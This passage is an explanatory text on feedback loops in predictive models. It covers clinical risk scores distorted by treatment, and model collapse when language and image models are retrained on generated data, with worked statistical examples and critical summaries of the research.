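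*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four clinical AI systems after a large healthcare organisation put them into use. In all four, predicted risks matched observed rates less closely than in the original tests. These changes were more closely associated with missing or late data than with changes in the patients. The study excluded systems that the organisation retrained during the period, so it could not test whether retraining worsened the mismatch. Successful treatment could also have caused some of the mismatch, but so could many other changes in a hospital.

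A mismatch like this can trigger harmful retraining. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, a preprint, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated extra treatment for patients flagged by a published hospital model. The more often treatment prevented the predicted outcome, the less accurate the model appeared, although its predictions had not changed. A hospital that monitored only apparent accuracy might replace a good model with one trained on records altered by the treatment.

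### What a hospital would have to record

Vaid and colleagues recommend tracking when predictions influence decisions, because most remedies need that information. A hospital would have to log the prediction, whether anyone saw it, and what they did next. This adds work for staff, and the log may miss part of the decision, such as when a doctor responds to an alert by watching a patient more closely without ordering a test or a drug.

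Even a complete log does not make the data safe to train on. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warn that keeping only patients who received a score but no treatment is not enough. Doctors may leave a patient untreated because they noticed something reassuring that the score did not include, so untreated patients are probably at lower risk than others with the same score. Adding treatment as an input can also distort the model's predictions. Sicker patients get more treatment, so the model may learn to associate treatment with danger and predict a higher risk for everyone who receives it.

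A more reliable method is to withhold the score for a random group of patients, treat them according to ordinary practice, and train the next model on their records. This is similar to hiding Zillow's estimate for randomly chosen homes. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) compares the method to a clinical trial. Withholding the score has a more serious drawback than hiding a home estimate, because some women in the pre-eclampsia example may not get aspirin that the score would have led doctors to give them. Ansari and colleagues add that withholding the score is harder to justify once the model becomes part of standard care.

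Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that avoiding a hold-out group can also harm patients, because the errors of a badly updated score affect everyone. The right size of the group depends on the population. In a simplified version of their argument, each of $n$ held-out patients loses a benefit worth $k$, while prediction errors cost each of $N$ patients an amount that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The total cost is

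$$kn + \frac{cN}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $c$ sets the scale of the prediction errors. The cost is lowest when $n$ grows in proportion to $N^{2/3}$. If the best group for 1,000 patients had 100 members, the best group for a million would have 10,000, or 1 per cent instead of 10. By contrast, the total cost of a score with a constant average error grows in direct proportion to $N$. The case for a hold-out group is therefore stronger for a national score like SPARRA than for a model used in one small hospital.

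Police could do something similar by assigning a few patrols at random. They would spend some time in places where they expected little crime, but what they found there would not depend on the program's past predictions.

### Estimating what would have happened

Causal adjustment estimates the missing outcomes without withholding the model from anyone. The method Ansari and colleagues propose first estimates how much the treatment reduces risk, then how many extra patients received it because of the model. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients and the model flags 200. The alerts raise the number of patients treated from 200 to 360. If treatment prevents the outcome in one of every four people who receive it, the extra 160 treatments prevent 40 cases. The hospital records 40 cases among the 200 flagged patients, so the alerts appear to be right 20 per cent of the time. Adding back the 40 prevented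 cases raises the figure to 40 per cent.

In their simulations, the corrected figures closely followed the true ones. But the method needs the figure of one in four as an input. A randomised trial of the treatment could provide it, though the result might not apply to this hospital's patients. To estimate it from ordinary records, researchers must account for every factor that affected both the doctors' decisions and the patients' outcomes, and no test can confirm that they have done so. The method also assumes that the model affects care only through its alerts, an assumption that fails if doctors can see the underlying risk score. For now, the method works only for yes-or-no outcomes and a single prediction per patient.

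Balcarcel and colleagues discuss a related approach in which the model estimates a patient's outcome under each available treatment, so a doctor can see who would benefit as well as who is in danger. This would help the transplant patient in their example, whose high risk of death is a poor guide to whether the machine would work. Such a model ideally needs data from randomised trials, which are expensive and can take several years. By the time the results arrive, patients and treatments may have changed enough that the model needs updating again.

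The correction for patrols was simpler because the program had set the chance of each patrol and could divide by it. In a hospital, doctors decide whom to treat, and nobody knows the exact probability that a given patient would be treated. Researchers have to estimate it from the same records they are trying to correct. They could check their estimates against a small hold-out group, but some patients would again have to go without the model.

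## A language model retrained on its own text

The police and hospital programs influenced which events were recorded, but those events had really happened. Text written by a language model can go straight into the next model's training data, with no real event in between. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues tested this loop over several generations, training each model mostly or entirely on text from the one before.

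### The experiment with OPT-125m

They used OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. Meta had already trained it on a large body of text, so the researchers only fine-tuned it, which means they continued the training on a smaller dataset. Their dataset was wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles with roughly two million tokens. The procedure had four steps:

1. Fine-tune the model on the real articles. The result is generation 0.
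2. Cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, give the model each block as a prompt, and have it predict the next 64 tokens.
3. Collect the predictions into a synthetic dataset the same size as the original.
4. Fine-tune generation 1 on this dataset, then go back to step 2 with the new model.

The prompts came from the real articles in every generation, so a model that made no errors would have reproduced the original dataset. The researchers chose each continuation with beam search, which builds a text token by token and here kept only the five most probable versions at each step. They ran each experiment five times with different random seeds.

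The experiment had two settings. In the first, each generation made five passes through its training data, and later generations received no original text. In the second, each generation made ten passes, and every training set included a random 10 per cent of the original data.

The main measure was perplexity on real Wikipedia text that the researchers had set aside for testing. If a model gives probability $p_i$ to the token that actually comes next at position $i$, its perplexity over $N$ tokens is

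$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20, as if it were guessing among 20 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better.

OPT-125m started with a perplexity of 115, and fine-tuning on the real articles reduced it to 34. Shumailov and colleagues report a loss of performance "from 20 to 28 perplexity points" in the setting without original data, but they do not explain how the 20 relates to the 34. A rise from 20 to 28 means that the typical probability of the correct token fell from 5 per cent to about 3.6 per cent. A perplexity of 28 is still far better than 115, so a model can learn a good deal about Wikipedia's style from another model's imitation of it.

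The researchers found only minor degradation when the training data included 10 per cent of the original data. They attribute this to the original data, but those models were also trained for twice as many passes through their data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of including it.

The researchers also used generation 0 to score how probable the later generations' passages were. Most passages became more probable, which suggests that the later models kept to generation 0's more predictable phrasing. But a growing minority were passages that generation 0 would almost never have produced. The later models had lost some of the variety in the real articles and added errors of their own.

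### From church towers to jackrabbits

One of the prompts was a passage about who designed medieval church towers. The output of generation 0 dated a church to the 18th century and then to the late 19th. Generation 1's output mentioned a St Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires. By generation 5 the output was a list of languages from English to Kyrgyz. In generation 9 it was a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails, though only the black-tailed and white-tailed kinds exist.

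This well-known example comes from a single prompt, and the decline was not steady. *The Curse of Recursion* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, includes a continuation from generation 7 that is an irrelevant but grammatical quotation from an invented newspaper interview. Generation 0 was also wrong about the church it described, so the example is better evidence of lost variety and relevance than of lost accuracy.

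Language models often repeat themselves, so the researchers tested whether repetition was causing the collapse by rerunning the experiment with a penalty on repeated phrases. Perplexity doubled compared with the original experiment, because the penalty pushed the models towards less probable continuations and their successors learned from those. Repetition is therefore not the whole explanation, although the penalty made the training data worse in another way.

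Beam search may be part of the explanation. Like the photograph tagger that always returned "nurse", it favours the most likely output, so it narrows the data even if the model has learned the original distribution perfectly. The experiment did not include a comparison with text generated by sampling each token according to its probability.

### What a small fine-tuned model can show

The experiment shows that a real language model can degrade noticeably within nine generations, even when every prompt is genuine text. The design probably limited the damage. Each training round began with a model that already contained what it had learned in Meta's training. The researchers also used the model that did best on real validation text as the base for later generations, and for this reason they expected collapse to be more pronounced in practice.

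Other features of the experiment make it hard to apply the result to commercial models. The Llama model that rated web pages for FineWeb-Edu has 560 times as many parameters as OPT-125m. Shumailov and colleagues write that they could easily reproduce their findings with larger models trained from scratch, but they did not try, citing the carbon emissions. In the earlier version of the paper, they reported "only early signs" of collapse in fine-tuned models. They also acknowledge that complete collapse may or may not occur after a few generations.

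The most common objection is that replacing the training data with generated text is unrealistic. *Simulating ‘tail Collapse’ in R*, a short web page, accepts the mathematics but calls the set-up highly artificial and unlike the way developers train models. *Collapse or Thrive?* (2024) quotes an investor who points out that nobody will replace the *Mona Lisa* or *The Lord of the Rings* with generated data. Developers who accumulate data keep such works in the training set, and *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that, according to later analyses, the severity of collapse depends on strong assumptions. Replacement is still useful to study because nothing in it corrects errors and the mathematics is simple.

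### Early and late collapse

Shumailov and colleagues define model collapse as a degenerative process in which data generated by one model pollute the next model's training set, so that the next model represents reality inaccurately. In early collapse, a model begins to lose information about the tails of the original distribution. In late collapse, it converges to a distribution that hardly resembles the original and often has much less variance.

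By these definitions, OPT-125m showed mainly early collapse. The researchers saw late collapse more clearly in simpler models, which they had the resources to train from scratch. One experiment in *The Curse of Recursion* started with points in two artificial clusters. In each generation, the researchers fitted two bell curves to 1,000 points and drew new points from those curves. By generation 50 the fitted clusters no longer matched the real ones, and by generation 2,000 they had lost almost all their spread. In another experiment, a neural network produced images of handwritten digits. After 20 generations, its images looked like a mixture of all the digits.

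The *Nature* paper attributes collapse to three sources of error:

- Statistical approximation error comes from having a finite sample. A rare case may be absent from the data by chance. The researchers consider this the primary source, and it disappears as the sample grows towards infinity.
- Functional expressivity error arises when the model cannot represent the real distribution, however much data it has.
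- Functional approximation error comes from the training procedure, for example from the way the algorithm adjusts the parameters or from the choice of loss. It would remain even with unlimited data and a model able to represent the distribution.

Their example of an expressivity error is fitting a single bell curve to two clusters. If the clusters have means of −4 and 4 and a variance of 1 each, the best single curve has a mean of 0 and a variance of 17. It puts about 19 per cent of its values between −1 and 1, compared with about 0.1 per cent of the real data. A second curve fitted to unlimited data from the first would match it exactly, so without the other two errors all of the damage occurs in the first generation. In practice the errors interact. A more flexible model might avoid the false values in the middle, but it might also reproduce chance patterns in its sample and pass them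 on.

### How rare cases disappear

*RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates the sampling error with a die. Someone rolls it ten times, never gets a two, and then reweights it to match the results, so that a two can never come up. In ten rolls of a fair die, there is a 73 per cent chance that at least one face will not appear.

If an event has probability $q$, a single draw misses it with probability $1-q$, and $M$ independent draws all miss it with probability

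$$(1-q)^M.$$

For $q = 0.01$ and $M = 100$ this is 37 per cent, the same as for the one-in-a-thousand trip in a sample of 1,000. When $q$ is small, the formula is close to $e^{-qM}$, so the result depends almost entirely on $qM$, the expected number of appearances. An event expected to appear three times is absent about 5 per cent of the time, and one expected to appear ten times is almost never absent.

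Now suppose each generation reproduces the frequencies in its training data exactly. Under replacement, an event missed once has a frequency of zero and never returns. An event that survives can still be lost later, because its frequency in the new sample becomes its probability in the next round. If it appears once in 100 draws, it again has a 37 per cent chance of being missed.

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how long rare words last. When a word is rare and the dataset is large, each copy of it leaves on average one copy in the next generation, but by chance it may leave none or several. Let $d_k$ be the probability that no copies descended from a single original are left after $k$ generations. All the copies it leaves in the next generation must die out within the remaining rounds, which gives

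$$d_{k+1} = e^{d_k - 1}, \qquad d_0 = 0.$$

A word that appears $\lambda$ times in the original data vanishes within $k$ generations with probability about $d_k^{\lambda}$. The table below uses this formula.

| Appearances in the original data | Lost after 1 generation | Lost after 10 generations | Lost after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 18% | 82% |
| 100 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 14% |

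The number of generations a model takes to lose a word therefore grows roughly in proportion to how often the word appeared in the original text. Suresh and colleagues conclude that a model would need very many generations to forget relatively frequent words, as long as it stays close to the frequencies in its data. A name or fact that appears only once or twice in the original text can disappear within a few generations.

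If the process continues long enough, only one alternative survives. Suppose that 20 per cent of texts use "lift" and 80 per cent use "elevator". The proportion drifts up and down at random until it reaches zero or 100 per cent, where it stays. The probability that "lift" survives is 20 per cent, because an alternative's chance of surviving equals its original share. In the urn model of police patrols, the split could settle in between because the urn kept every earlier ball. Replacement discards the earlier data, so each new sample can move the proportion as easily as the last one did.

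In a real language model, unlike in this calculation, a lost phrase could in principle return, because a neural network gives a small probability to many phrases that were not in its training data. But methods such as beam search favour common phrases, so rare ones disappear sooner than they would with random sampling.

### Why the spread shrinks

Suppose travel times on a road follow a bell curve (a normal, or Gaussian, distribution) with a mean of four minutes and a standard deviation of one minute. Each generation estimates the mean and variance from $n$ trips, then draws $n$ synthetic trips from a bell curve with those values. The next generation uses only the synthetic trips.

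The average of $n$ trips misses the mean of the curve behind them by a random amount whose variance is $\sigma^2/n$. The next generation treats the resulting value as correct and adds an independent error of its own. An error in the mean thus has a loop gain of one, and nothing pulls it back. The expected squares of independent errors add up, and the estimated variance is right on average in every generation, so after $t$ generations

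$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\mu_t-\mu_0)^2\right] = \frac{t}{n}\,\sigma_0^2.$$

The variance behaves differently because each generation multiplies it by a random factor $F$. Suresh and colleagues give the distribution of this factor as $\chi^2_{n-1}/(n-1)$, where $\chi^2_{n-1}$ is the sum of the squares of $n-1$ independent draws from a standard bell curve. The factor has an average of exactly 1 and a variance of $2/(n-1)$. To follow a long product of such factors, it helps to add their logarithms. For values near 1,

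$$\ln F \approx (F-1) - \tfrac{1}{2}(F-1)^2.$$

The first term averages zero and the second averages $-1/(n-1)$. After $t$ generations the logarithm of the variance has fallen by about $t/(n-1)$, and the typical variance is

$$\sigma_t^2 \approx \sigma_0^2\, e^{-t/(n-1)}.$$

For $n = 101$ and $t = 100$, the expected squared drift of the mean is about 0.99 times the original variance, and the typical variance is about 0.37 times the original. In the traffic example, the mean has drifted by roughly a minute and the standard deviation has shrunk from 60 seconds to about 36. Even if the mean had stayed at four minutes, the share of trips longer than seven minutes would have fallen from about one in 740 to less than one in two million.

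The variance can vanish even though its estimator is unbiased, because a few runs can gain enough variance to keep the average constant while the others lose almost all of theirs. Suppose that each generation multiplies the variance by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal chances, so that the average factor is 1. After two generations, the four equally likely results are 2.25, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25. They still average 1, but three of the four are below 1. With each further generation, the average depends on fewer and fewer runs. The next table shows the same effect for $n = 101$, with the original variance as the unit.

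| Generations | Expected squared drift of the mean | Average variance over all runs | Typical variance | Runs with more variance than at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.90 | 41% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.37 | 24% |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 1 | 0.00005 | 1% |

A developer has only one run, so the typical value is a better guide than the average. The same few runs account for much of the growing drift of the mean. In a typical run, the mean stops moving as the variance approaches zero, usually within one or two original standard deviations of its starting value.

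The shrinkage also appears in the standard deviation. *Simulating ‘tail Collapse’ in R* points out that the square root of an unbiased variance estimate is, on average, slightly smaller than the true standard deviation. With 101 trips in each generation, the shortfall is about a quarter of one per cent per generation, but it compounds, and after 100 generations the average standard deviation has fallen by about 22 per cent.

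The derivation also explains how Shumailov and colleagues can calculate that the variance of the generated values grows in proportion to $1 + t/n$ and yet prove that the variance collapses to zero. The growing variance is taken across all possible runs, whose means increasingly differ, while the collapsing variance is the spread within one run.

### How sample size changes the rate

For samples of size $n$, the typical variance halves after about $0.69(n-1)$ generations. That is 69 generations for samples of 101, but almost 700,000 for samples of a million. Suresh and colleagues conclude from a similar result that collapse could be very slow in practice if developers' fitting methods are close to optimal. Their analysis covers simple distributions and complete replacement of the data in each generation.

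Finite samples alone do not explain all the experimental results. With 1,000 points per generation, sampling error would typically reduce the variance of a single bell curve by about 5 per cent in 50 generations, but the two-cluster model was already badly wrong by then. Two clusters are harder to fit than one, and errors in assigning points to them can compound. The OPT-125m models degraded in far fewer generations, even with much more data. The loss of very rare phrases may account for some of this degradation, but the training procedure and beam search probably also contributed.

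Larger samples in later generations would limit how far the mean drifts. Its expected squared drift, as a fraction of the original variance, is the sum of $1/n$ over all generations, which stays finite only if the sample size grows faster than the number of generations. With 100 trips in the first generation, 400 in the second, 900 in the third and so on, the expected squared drift never exceeds about 1.6 per cent of the original variance. But generation 100 would need a million synthetic trips to preserve the information from the first 100 real trips.

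### Larger models and factual answers

Later experiments have used models that companies trained to follow instructions. In *No Model Required* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 64 times as many parameters as OPT-125m, on its own output for six generations. They used QLoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small number of added ones. Despite the model's greater size, its text became more repetitive, with a smaller vocabulary and a narrower range of sentence structures. *SynthSentry* reports, in its survey of earlier work, that image generators and code-writing models also degrade when they train on their own output.

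A model that writes well but gets facts wrong may be harder to notice than one that repeats itself. In *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether factual accuracy can fall while the answers still look normal. They used Gemma 3 1B IT, an instruction-tuned model from Google with a billion parameters, which is larger than OPT-125m but still small. The training text came from 8,000 passages of wikitext2, each 64 tokens long. In separate experiments, machine-written continuations made up 25, 50 or 100 per cent of the training data. The researchers made only half a pass through the data in each generation to observe gradual changes.

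Keisha and colleagues tested each generation on 500 questions from MMLU, the knowledge test that Hugging Face had used for FineWeb-Edu. The questions covered global facts, geography, world religions, American history and world history. They divide the decline into three stages. At first, the model answers accurately and follows instructions. In the second stage, which they call knowledge collapse, accuracy falls but the model still gives confident answers in the right form. Finally, accuracy approaches the 25 per cent expected from guessing and the output becomes incoherent.

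The share of synthetic text affected the speed and form of the decline. Accuracy held up until the later generations with 25 per cent synthetic text and fell sooner with 50 per cent, but in both cases the model kept answering in the expected form. With 100 per cent, the middle stage was short. In one continuation from generation 8, the model repeated "the neighboring kingdoms of the neighboring kingdoms" several times, and by generation 15 the output had broken down into symbols.

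One question was why the Spanish had come to the Americas. The correct answer was to expand the territories under Spanish control. With 25 per cent synthetic text, the generation 4 model chose this answer, but the generation 6 model chose "Escaping oppression at home". By generation 10, the model gave this wrong answer a probability of 98 per cent. A user who relied on the answer's tone or the model's confidence would have had no sign that it was wrong.

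The results call for some caution because generation 0 is the unmodified model in all three experiments, yet the paper shows it answering the Spanish question correctly in two of them and incorrectly in the third. The evidence that the model stayed fluent is also mixed. Its answers kept their form at 25 and 50 per cent synthetic text, but ratings from a separate program that checked for gibberish showed some deterioration at every synthetic share. "Fluency" here mostly means that the model could still produce a short, well-formed answer.

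The experiments also do not show clearly that the model lost the facts themselves. The Spanish question came with a historical passage about Hernán Cortés, so it tested reading as well as memory. The form of the questions mattered too. With 50 per cent synthetic text, Keisha and colleagues asked the American history questions in three ways and averaged the scores over ten generations:

| How the question was asked | Average accuracy | Generation in which accuracy collapsed |
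|---|---|---|
| Options in words, with a request for a short answer | 72% | 8 |
| Lettered options | 58% | 7 |
| Lettered options after three worked examples | 41% | 6 |

A model that can answer a question in one form but not in another still has some of the relevant knowledge but has trouble using it. Extra examples normally help a language model, but here performance fell fastest when they were included. The researchers suggest that the models had learned repetitive patterns from the synthetic text and that the examples gave them more text to apply those patterns to.

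The sampling method may also have sped up the decline. The program drew each token only from the most probable ones, which together made up 95 per cent of the total probability. If every generation learned the resulting distribution perfectly and then cut up to 5 per cent from it again, as little as $0.95^{10}$, or 60 per cent, of the original probability would remain after ten rounds, even with infinite samples. The half-pass of training and the real text in two of the experiments would have slowed this, but the sampling method still seems to deserve its own experiment.

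Keisha and colleagues also tried a remedy that did not require a larger share of real text. They built a training set from Wikipedia passages about religion and repeated the experiment. Accuracy on questions about world religions fell by 0.05 percentage points per generation, compared with 0.84 points when the training set used general Wikipedia text. However, they had chosen the passages partly for their similarity to the test questions, and they report the benefit only for that subject. A developer of a general-purpose model would also need to know whether it kept its knowledge of other subjects, such as history and geography.

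## Retraining with real data kept in the mix

Shumailov and colleagues found only minor damage to OPT-125m when a tenth of the original articles stayed in each training set. A developer can usually keep all of the original data, since training a model does not use it up. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues tested how much this helps in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). They compared replacement, where each model's output replaces the earlier data, with accumulation, where the output is added to it.

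### Children's stories, molecules and faces

The main experiment used TinyStories, a collection of short stories at a kindergarten reading level with about 470 million tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories, but the stories count as real data here because the new models' task was to learn to write stories like them.

In each generation, the researchers trained a new language model from scratch, in one pass through the training set, and had it generate a dataset as large as TinyStories. The generation 1 model trained on TinyStories alone. Under replacement, each later model trained only on the dataset generated by the model before it. Under accumulation, each later model trained on TinyStories and every dataset generated so far. The table gives each model's loss on real stories held out for testing. This loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better.

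| Model | Generation 1 | Generation 4, accumulation | Generation 4, replacement | Generation 10, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| The same, low temperature | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 | not run |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 | not run |
| Llama 2, 126 million | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not run |

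Ten generations of replacement raised the smallest model's perplexity from about 6 to 18. Temperature controls how strongly the program favours likely tokens. At 1.0, the usual setting here, the program follows the model's own probabilities, and at 0.3 it picks common continuations much more often. At 0.3, perplexity reached about 19,000, which supports the suspicion that beam search contributed to the decline of OPT-125m.

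Under accumulation, later models also had more training data. To check whether quantity alone explained the result, the researchers enlarged the purely synthetic dataset to match. With this larger dataset, the smallest model's loss in generation 4 was 2.18, better than with ordinary replacement but clearly worse than with accumulation.

The slight fall in loss under accumulation could come from extra training steps, since one pass through a larger dataset involves more of them. It does not show that the synthetic stories taught the models anything new. In a test with a fifth of TinyStories, the loss was 2.56 after one pass through the real stories and 2.28 in generation 4 under accumulation. Three passes through the real stories alone lowered it to 1.99.

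The researchers repeated the comparison with two other kinds of model. One generated the three-dimensional shapes of drug-like molecules, and its loss stayed roughly constant over eight generations of accumulation. The other generated faces. Its loss rose even under accumulation, but much more slowly than under replacement, and replacement eventually made all the faces look alike. Under accumulation, the model rarely generated new faces with glasses, although the data still included people wearing them and the model could reconstruct a photograph of one. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also mention an earlier study, with a different type of model and much less data, in which quality fell quickly despite accumulation. They could not explain the difference.

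### Why keeping old data limits the drift

The travel-time example from the replacement calculation also shows how accumulation works. As before, each batch of $n$ trips adds a sampling error with variance $\sigma_0^2/n$. If the real trips have an error of $e_1$, the first model's mean is $\mu_1 = \mu_0 + e_1$, where $\mu_0$ is the true mean. The trips it generates have an average of $\mu_1 + e_2$. Replacement would pass on the whole of $e_2$, but under accumulation the next model averages the old and new trips:

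$$\mu_2 = \frac{\mu_1 + (\mu_1 + e_2)}{2} = \mu_1 + \frac{e_2}{2}.$$

By generation $t$, there are $t-1$ earlier batches with a combined average of $\mu_{t-1}$, and one new batch with an average of $\mu_{t-1}+e_t$. Averaging all of them gives

$$\mu_t = \mu_{t-1} + \frac{e_t}{t}.$$

The errors are independent. If the spread of the trips stays about the same, the expected squared drift is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\mu_t-\mu_0)^2\right] = \frac{\sigma_0^2}{n}\left(1+\frac14+\frac19+\dots+\frac1{t^2}\right) < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,\frac{\sigma_0^2}{n} \approx 1.64\,\frac{\sigma_0^2}{n}.$$

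For linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship between inputs and an answer, Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that the expected squared drift stays below $\pi^2/6$ (about 1.64) times the first generation's, however many generations follow. *Universality of the $\pi^2/6$ Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) examines how generally this bound applies.

The next table gives the expected squared drift for $n = 101$, as a fraction of the original variance. In the middle column, each generation trains only on the previous generation's output but gets as many trips as it would under accumulation.

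| Generations | Replacement | Replacement with growing synthetic sets | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.029 | 0.015 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.051 | 0.016 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 0.074 | 0.016 |

After 100 generations, the average travel time is typically off by about eight seconds under accumulation and a minute under replacement. With growing synthetic sets, the drift has no upper limit, but it increases only logarithmically with the number of generations. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) adds that the sets must grow faster still if the fitting method is biased.

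By generation 100, only 1 per cent of the accumulated data is real. The drift stays small because each new error is heavily diluted when it enters the data. Old errors do not shrink, however, because the formula for $\mu_t$ carries $\mu_{t-1}$ over in full. An existing error therefore has a loop gain of one, and no later generation corrects the first model's error $e_1$.

Accumulation also protects rare cases. A word that appears once in the original data has an 84 per cent chance of disappearing within ten generations of replacement. Under accumulation, the original copy stays in the data. If each model reproduces the frequencies in its training data exactly, the chance that none of the first ten synthetic datasets contains another copy is

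$$e^{-(1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1{10})} \approx 5\%.$$

The face generator shows how this can fail in practice, because it did not reproduce the frequency of glasses in its data.

### A fixed training budget

Under accumulation, generation 100 has 100 times as much data to train on as generation 1. A developer who cannot train on that much data might train each model on a random sample of fixed size from the accumulated data. Kazdan and colleagues compared this method with replacement and full accumulation in *Collapse or Thrive?*. They fitted bell curves, estimated distributions by placing a small bump on each data point (kernel density estimation), and fine-tuned language models. Replacement led to collapse in all three settings, while full accumulation kept the loss stable. With fixed-size samples, the loss rose slowly.

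A rough calculation for the travel-time average suggests why the decline is slow. Each model trains on only $n$ trips, so its sampling error doesn't shrink as data accumulates. But the trips it generates are a shrinking part of the accumulated data, so that error has less effect on later models. The expected squared error levels off at about $3.3\,\sigma_0^2/n$, twice the limit for full accumulation. This calculation covers only the average, and a small sample can easily miss a rare trip that is still in the accumulated data.

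### One graph, two conclusions

Alemohammad and colleagues studied similar loops with image generators in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (2023). As *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024) explains, they compared three arrangements and trained every model from scratch. In the "fully synthetic loop", each model learned only from generated images. The "synthetic augmentation loop" added generated images to a fixed set of real ones, and the "fresh data loop" added new real images in every generation. Only the fresh data loop avoided a decline in quality.

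Most of these experiments used a fixed amount of synthetic data from the latest model, but one let synthetic images accumulate alongside the real ones. In that experiment, a model called StyleGAN2 generated faces, and a score measuring their distance from real images doubled by the fifth generation, then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues concluded that a fixed set of real data only delays an inevitable decline. Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same graph that accumulation avoids collapse, because the score had stopped getting worse.

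Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trace the disagreement to definitions. Alemohammad's team counted any loss of quality as collapse, while Gerstgrasser's team counted only a loss that grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 publications on model collapse and found eight definitions, which fall into three families:

- **Error on real data.** The error rises catastrophically, rises at all compared with training on real data, or grows without limit over the generations.
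- **The shape of the distribution.** The variance shrinks towards zero, distinct groups of cases vanish or merge, the tail disappears, or the model produces things that the real process never would.
- **The value of more data.** Extra training data improve the model less than they would if all the data were real.

Some papers also switch between definitions. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the perplexity of OPT-125m in *The Curse of Recursion* rose at first, then fell and levelled off at 12.5 to 50 per cent above its starting point. The improbable passages in the later models' output count as collapse under one definition, even though perplexity did not show the unlimited growth that another definition requires.

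*Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) distinguishes between mitigating the decline and preventing it. A method mitigates the decline if quality levels off below that of the first generation, and prevents it if quality does not fall. By this standard, accumulation mitigated the StyleGAN2 model's decline. Preventing a decline usually takes information from outside the loop, such as new real data or a verifier.

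### How much new real data is enough?

Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025), in *Lost in Retraining*, found that a single real data point per generation can prevent total collapse, even alongside a nearly unlimited amount of synthetic data. Their proof covers exponential families, a group of simple distributions that includes the bell curve. In one example, which modeled random counts, one outside observation per generation stopped the collapse, but a prior assumption about the average did not.

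Suppose the spread of travel times is known, and each generation estimates the average from $M$ trips generated by the previous model and one real trip. The synthetic trips pass on the old error, and the real trip pulls the average slightly towards the truth. The loop gain is therefore $M/(M+1)$, just below one, so each error gradually fades over later generations.

Each generation also adds new sampling errors, which partly offset this correction. According to Jangjoo and colleagues' formula for the long-run distribution, the average varies around the true value with a variance of $\sigma_0^2/2$, however large $M$ is. The model avoids collapse, but its average is only as accurate as an estimate from two real trips. If the standard deviation is one minute, a model trained on a million synthetic trips and one real trip in every generation would typically be off by about 42 seconds. Jangjoo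 and colleagues also caution that large neural networks work under very different conditions from the ones they analysed.

In practice, a developer who collects web pages usually gets a mixture of real and synthetic text and cannot reliably separate them. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, analyse this case for bell curves under accumulation. In round $t$, a share $\alpha_t$ of the new data comes from the current model and the rest is real. The new batch makes up a fraction $w_t$ of all the data. They prove that the model eventually learns the true distribution if, and only if,

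$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}(1-\alpha_t)\,w_t = \infty.$$

Each term is the share of the whole dataset that consists of newly added real data. The condition holds if the real share of each new batch is fixed at any level above zero, or even if it falls towards zero slowly enough. With batches of equal size, $w_t$ is roughly $1/t$. If the real share falls as $1/\ln t$, the sum grows without limit, but if it falls as $1/\sqrt t$, the sum is finite and the error never disappears. After a million rounds, the real share is still about 7 per cent under the first rule, but only 0.1 per cent under the second.

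Learning can be extremely slow, however. With equal batches and a constant synthetic share $\alpha$, an error carried over from the previous round is multiplied by about

$$1-\frac{1-\alpha}{t}.$$

This loop gain approaches one as the dataset grows, because each new batch has less influence. When 90 per cent of the new data is synthetic, about half of the first round's error remains after 1,000 rounds. The table shows how much a large dataset must grow to halve the expected squared error of the mean.

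| Synthetic share of new data | Growth needed to halve the squared error |
|---|---|
| Below 50% | 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 32 times |
| 99% | about $10^{15}$ times |
| 100% | impossible |

As long as most of the new data is real, the squared error falls in inverse proportion to the amount of data, just as it would with real data alone. Once most of the new data is synthetic, the error falls much more slowly, and telling real data from synthetic helps much more. In simulations with a million data points, detecting synthetic data perfectly reduced the squared error about a thousandfold when 90 to 95 per cent of the new data was synthetic.

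Turgeman and Tirer also trained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, without telling it which images were real. With any fixed share of new real images, its output stayed better than the first model's. With no new real images, quality never improved, but it did not deteriorate without limit. When the synthetic share was high, improvement eventually stopped, which the theory does not predict. Turgeman and Tirer suggest this happened because the model or the training method was too simple.

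### When models learn from one another

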